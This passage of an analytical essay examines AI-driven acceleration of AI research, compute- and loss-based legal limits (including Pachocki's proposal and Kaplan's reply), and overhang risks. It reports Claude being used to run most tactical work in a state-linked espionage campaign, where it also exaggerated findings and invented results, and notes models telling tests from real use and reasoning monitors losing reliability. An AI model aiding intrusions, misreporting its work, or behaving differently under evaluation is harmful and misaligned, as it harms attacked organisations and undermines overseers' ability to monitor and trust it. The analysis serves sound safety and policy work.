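The highest estimate implies more acceleration than METR found. Cotra's explanation is that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for improvements getting harder. At twice the pace, labour has to keep growing faster to maintain that pace, so she thinks Anthropic may now need about a tenfold gain in labour. But staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

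### The AI Futures Project's error

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project, which had already tried to model how AI would speed up AI research. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's figures, because 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. In the forecast they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose version was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

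Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate that the speed-up was 1.5 or more, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and flaws in their model's structure, but did not reach a firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their leading explanations is that AI may speed up research a great deal before it fully automates coding, for example by writing most of the code while people fix the rest. The AI Futures Model treats full automation of coding as a major milestone. If that is the main reason, the model underweighted people and AI working together,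 which is close to underweighting integration. But the 1.7 could also be too high, in which case the model's error is smaller than it looks.

The group's new forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate. All of the forecasters now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring an AI researcher that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. When the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating from the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. These dates don't independently confirm one another, because they all draw on METR's findings or Anthropic's data.

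### Did more research compute cause some of the acceleration?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out extra compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI assistance gives a company a strong reason to buy more compute. Each additional chip becomes more useful when researchers can write and launch more experiments.

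Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and Anthropic triples its research compute. Progress is then three times as fast under the formula, because 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. Labour supplies 55% of the logarithmic gain and compute the rest. If METR's 80% combines both effects, AI's direct share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half and says this conclusion does not depend on the exact equation.

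Anthropic has been buying more compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that growing revenue brings more money for compute, and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But the spending totals include the chips that serve customers and train final models, and steady fourfold annual growth would not by itself explain why progress sped up in late 2025. Tadepalli's account holds only if research compute grew faster than before, and Anthropic has not published how fast it grew.

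The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and one could reasonably credit AI with both. A forecaster still has to separate them, because Anthropic can copy a better coding agent across the company in a day, but new chips cost money and take time to install. An acceleration that needs both could slow down when the supply of chips slows.

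The table shows how much these choices matter. It multiplies the increase in speed by AI's share of it, which is only a rough way to divide the credit.

| Speed relative to before | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 44% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 44% | 1.2 |

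The bottom two rows are close to what Greenblatt expected for 2026. The case that forecasters badly underestimated AI's contribution therefore depends on the Anthropic-only estimate and, to a lesser degree, on METR's 80%.

### Did Anthropic adopt reasoning training late?

AI's role would be smaller still if, as nostalgebraist suggested, Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training about a year after OpenAI. In that case, METR compared periods before and after Anthropic made full use of reasoning training, and much of the acceleration would have happened even without AI helping the researchers.

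Two pieces of evidence fit this explanation. Reasoning models seemed to drive the earlier accelerations that Epoch AI measured. METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies, as one would expect if some of them had sped up before Anthropic did. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate might be too high.

The account explains progress in the autumn of 2026 less well. METR agreed that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the current acceleration. But reasoning training produced a lasting increase in the rate of progress elsewhere, so Anthropic's continued fast progress a year later doesn't prove that AI was responsible. A further acceleration in 2027, without a new training method or a matching rise in compute, would be much harder to attribute to reasoning training.

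One unusually large model may also have made the trend look steeper. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than Anthropic's usual trend predicts, in which case progress could slow again afterwards. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for independent ones. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with little change in the underlying rate. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the faster trend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

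### Can faster engineering produce a different kind of model?

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, lets the public see what AI contributes to this kind of work. An April 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, classifies the human and AI contributions to the contest. This approach is better than counting lines of code because a change qualifies only if it makes training faster. But the contest mainly tests refinement. An AI system that set every record would show that it could speed up this part of engineering, but not that it could choose a good research direction for a company.

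Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on training open language models, expects AI to speed up engineering without producing fundamentally different models. On this view, companies would clean data, fix training problems and test refinements faster, and so improve current methods sooner. Forecasters should then predict earlier dates for benchmarks on which current methods are already improving, but not necessarily for abilities that may need a new principle, such as learning continuously from experience.

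METR's finding that AI does not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training supports Lambert's view for now. But reasoning models, which combined mostly known methods, are a reason not to push that view too far. Faster engineering lets researchers try more such combinations, and some may again produce unexpectedly capable models, though nobody can know in advance how many of those combinations remain to be found.

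Naam's scepticism, described above, is about the gap between benchmarks and real research. The same doubt applies to METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain. But a gap in the level of performance does not by itself refute an acceleration. If the real tasks AI could handle were always a thirtieth as long as benchmarks suggest, both lengths would still grow at the same rate. Naam's argument would count against METR's doubling only if the gap were widening, for example because companies were improving AI mainly at tasks with checkable answers.

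Tom Davidson examined a different limit. Some algorithms, as discussed earlier, help more as training runs get larger, so part of what looks like better software is really the result of more compute. Without larger training runs, that part of the improvement would disappear. This matters for what researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself through better software while the supply of chips barely grows.

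Davidson's reply rests on his guess that companies measure new methods only against those of a year earlier. Suppose a company measures a threefold gain in efficiency over a year in which training runs grew by a factor of 4.1. If the advantage of the new methods doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the growth in compute contributed a factor of about 1.5 and the methods themselves contributed the remaining factor of 2. With no growth in compute, efficiency would still double each year, which is about 60% of the original pace on a logarithmic scale. Scale-dependent algorithms would therefore mean a slower initial pace for a software-driven explosion, but they would not rule it out.

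An AI agent can test a small refinement in thousands of small runs, but a design whose advantage appears only at large scale needs large runs. More labour does little to reduce the number of large runs needed unless researchers learn to predict their results from small ones. The 0.45 exponent for compute is probably too low for research on such designs and too high for routine refinement, so AI is likely to speed up integration before it speeds up the search for another method like the transformer.

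## What should risk forecasts and safety limits measure?

If AI speeds up integration first, companies can make their models more capable without much larger training runs. That is a problem for AI safety laws, because most of them use the size of the training run to decide which models to cover.

### Legal limits based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's law uses the same threshold. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and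 incident reporting.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's chips. Compute also has some connection with capability over the long run. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that important new algorithms tend to come from developers with access to a lot of compute, and that AI has become more intelligent over several years as developers moved to larger computers.

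But a fixed compute limit covers less each year as training methods improve. If pretraining efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2026 can match a 10²⁶-operation run from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European limit.

Both the European and Californian laws count the compute used in later training as well as pretraining, but later training can add a lot of capability with little compute. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the techniques they studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ and still fall below California's limit. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer, or a harness that another company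 builds after the model's release.

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the limit, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not reliably tell which models were above the limit. Anthropic is still subject to SB 53 if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report, do not apply to models below that limit.

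The laws include some ways to correct this. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ limit if it judges the model comparably capable to those above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. Lowering the compute limit would cover more models, including many that are no longer unusual, but still would not account for a better harness. A regulator could instead look at a company's total compute, which has grown quickly at Anthropic.

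California is considering broader changes. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's systems. In November, the state's advisers recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Repeated testing would detect gains from later training that a compute limit misses. California would still have to choose which companies to test, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

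### Pachocki's case for limits on loss

In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The full passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), bases these limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so loss would not be the only test.

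How soon such a limit would matter depends on the recent change in OpenAI's loss curve. At the 2026 rate, a successor to a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach that range within about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. A developer who reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute still reaches the limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and build limits around.

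Loss may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which benchmarks cannot do. Benchmarks have also become less trustworthy. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Developers, however, measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning has taught it to pursue a good score.

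Pachocki's best argument connects loss with monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning to detect misbehavior. In his September essay, Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining can do more without writing their reasoning down. If he is right, falling loss makes models more capable and harder to monitor, which is a good reason to tie the limit to both loss and monitoring.

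### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he objects to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his objections and Anthropic's figures.

He mainly objects that loss cannot measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, that limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

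A developer could also raise the loss without making the model weaker. For example, it could take 5% of the probability from every prediction and spread it over random tokens. Each correct token would then get about 0.95 times as much probability as before, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, which equals four months of progress at the 2026 rate. The model would still rank the likely tokens in the same order, and the developer could undo the change at any time.

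Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

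In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept much of this but still favour the proposal. They think outside auditors could catch obvious cheating by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Subtler cheating would be harder to identify, because a company might have ordinary reasons for changing its training objective or the way it splits text into tokens. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case a loss limit could come too late to delay that outcome.

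Comparing loss between companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Developers could report loss per character on a shared set of text, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could prepare.

Kaplan's objections are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. Kaplan's preferred measures have weaknesses too. A company can test a finished model only after training it, whereas it can track loss during pretraining and stop at a limit. The capability indices may also be missing something, since they did not rise faster when loss fell sharply in 2026.

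### A cyberattack built from ordinary tools

New software built around an existing model can make the model more dangerous without changing its compute or loss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a prominent example. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

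The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Their own software coordinated these tools through Claude, and Anthropic describes this work as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. If staff time had been the main constraint, this would have let the same people run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to become capable of similar attacks.

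Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as new as reported. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get results from these models that other users couldn't. Others compared the system to hacking toolkits that had automated parts of an attack for years. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that defenders would need to look for the same attackers. The lack of these traces also made the account hard to check.

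Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work. This was a serious limitation because the attackers had to check its claims. A forecaster who read "80–90%" as almost complete automation would therefore have expected fully autonomous attacks too soon. But the critics' observation that the tools were old does not count against the integration claim. An assessment that tested only whether Claude could invent a new kind of attack would have missed how much more work it let a team do with familiar ones.

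### Is it safer to use up the potential early?

The tools and the model were both available before the attackers combined them. AI researchers use the word "overhang" for this kind of unused potential, which someone can quickly turn into capability. In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that using up an overhang early may be safer.

Christiano thought agents built from language models were weak mainly because few people had invested in them, and that companies would make the easy improvements quickly once there was enough money in it. If developers made those improvements while models were still weak, people would see how agents fail before the failures became very dangerous, and agents would improve less suddenly when a stronger model arrived. He also thought such agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because they divide a task into steps that people can read. He preferred this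 to getting the same capability by further training a system nobody understands.

Building better agents early also has drawbacks. Successful products attract money and researchers, which can lead to stronger models sooner. Christiano accepted that publishing information about agents might increase investment, but thought the benefits were larger. Companies also train new models inside harnesses, so work on agents can add to models' unused potential as well as reduce it. Criminals and spies can use better agents too, as the espionage case illustrates. And the argument that agents are easy to monitor has weakened since 2023, given what Pachocki reports about reading models' reasoning.

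Companies have since built agents on a large scale for commercial reasons, so the unused potential in harnesses may now be fairly small, at least for fixing bugs. A loss limit would create a different kind of unused potential, because companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run, then use them all when the limit ended. Other developers could also steal the methods or learn of them through leaks.

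Suppose the capability of a company's AI models normally rises by 15 points a year. A limit stops this rise for a year, during which research continues at two-thirds of its usual pace and produces 10 points' worth of unused improvements. When the limit ends, research returns to its usual pace and the company needs three months to train a new model. Capability rises by almost 14 points in those three months. It is still 5 points, or four months, behind where it would have been without the limit, but people have much less time to adapt.

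Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They prefer a limit that also restricts research on training methods. Other ways of slowing AI also leave unused potential. If companies move chips away from capabilities research, they can move them back. If they have to wait before deploying a model, their unreleased models become more capable than the public ones. The length of the delay and the size of the later jump both depend on how much potential builds up, which developers could measure.

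### Measurements a forecaster could publish

Forecasters could publish each model's results in two harnesses, one plain and one as good as they can build or find, along with the cost and number of attempts. The difference shows how much capability the plain test misses, which matters when a company bases its safeguards on test scores. Suppose a company requires extra protection for any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. If it ran only the plain test, it would release a model that completes 42% in a plain harness and 55% in a strong one without that protection. If the gap shrinks from one model to the next, that would suggest that newer models can do more of what harnesses used to add.

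They could also repeat Liu and Han's comparison of old and new harnesses every year, using the same model each time to measure what newer software adds. Running the old harness with the newest model would show whether the gains from better models and better harnesses depend on each other, as in this made-up example.

| | Last year's harness | This year's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 40% | 46% |
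| This year's model | 60% | 75% |

The new harness adds 6 points to the old model but 15 to the new one. A forecaster who tested the harness only on the frozen old model would underestimate it, because 9 of the 15 points appear only when the new harness is used with the new model. The test needs new tasks each year, so that developers cannot improve the score by fitting their harness to known ones.

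A company could do the same with a base model by giving it each year's latest post-training. The results would show how much capability developers can still add when loss stays fixed, which is central to the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan. If the model gained 2 points a year, a loss limit would be fairly effective, but if it gained 15, the limit would leave most progress untouched.

Forecasters also need to report benchmark scores alongside results from real work, such as the share of employees' tasks that agents complete, how often a person has to step in, and how many finished products result. If scores rise but these results don't improve, forecasts probably predict economic effects too early. The comparison would work best with a regular random sample of tasks, because employees learn over time which tasks to give an agent. For misuse, the equivalent would be a count of confirmed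 incidents, with an estimate of how much work people still did in each.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models and to progress in monitoring them. If AI's share increased, forecasts based on past rates of progress might be too slow. Regulators would have reason for concern if monitoring results worsened, even with no change in capability.

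Some of these results would help competitors or attackers, especially the details of a strong harness for dangerous tasks. Developers could publish the scores and give the rest to outside auditors. Pachocki already wants such auditors to enforce safety standards.
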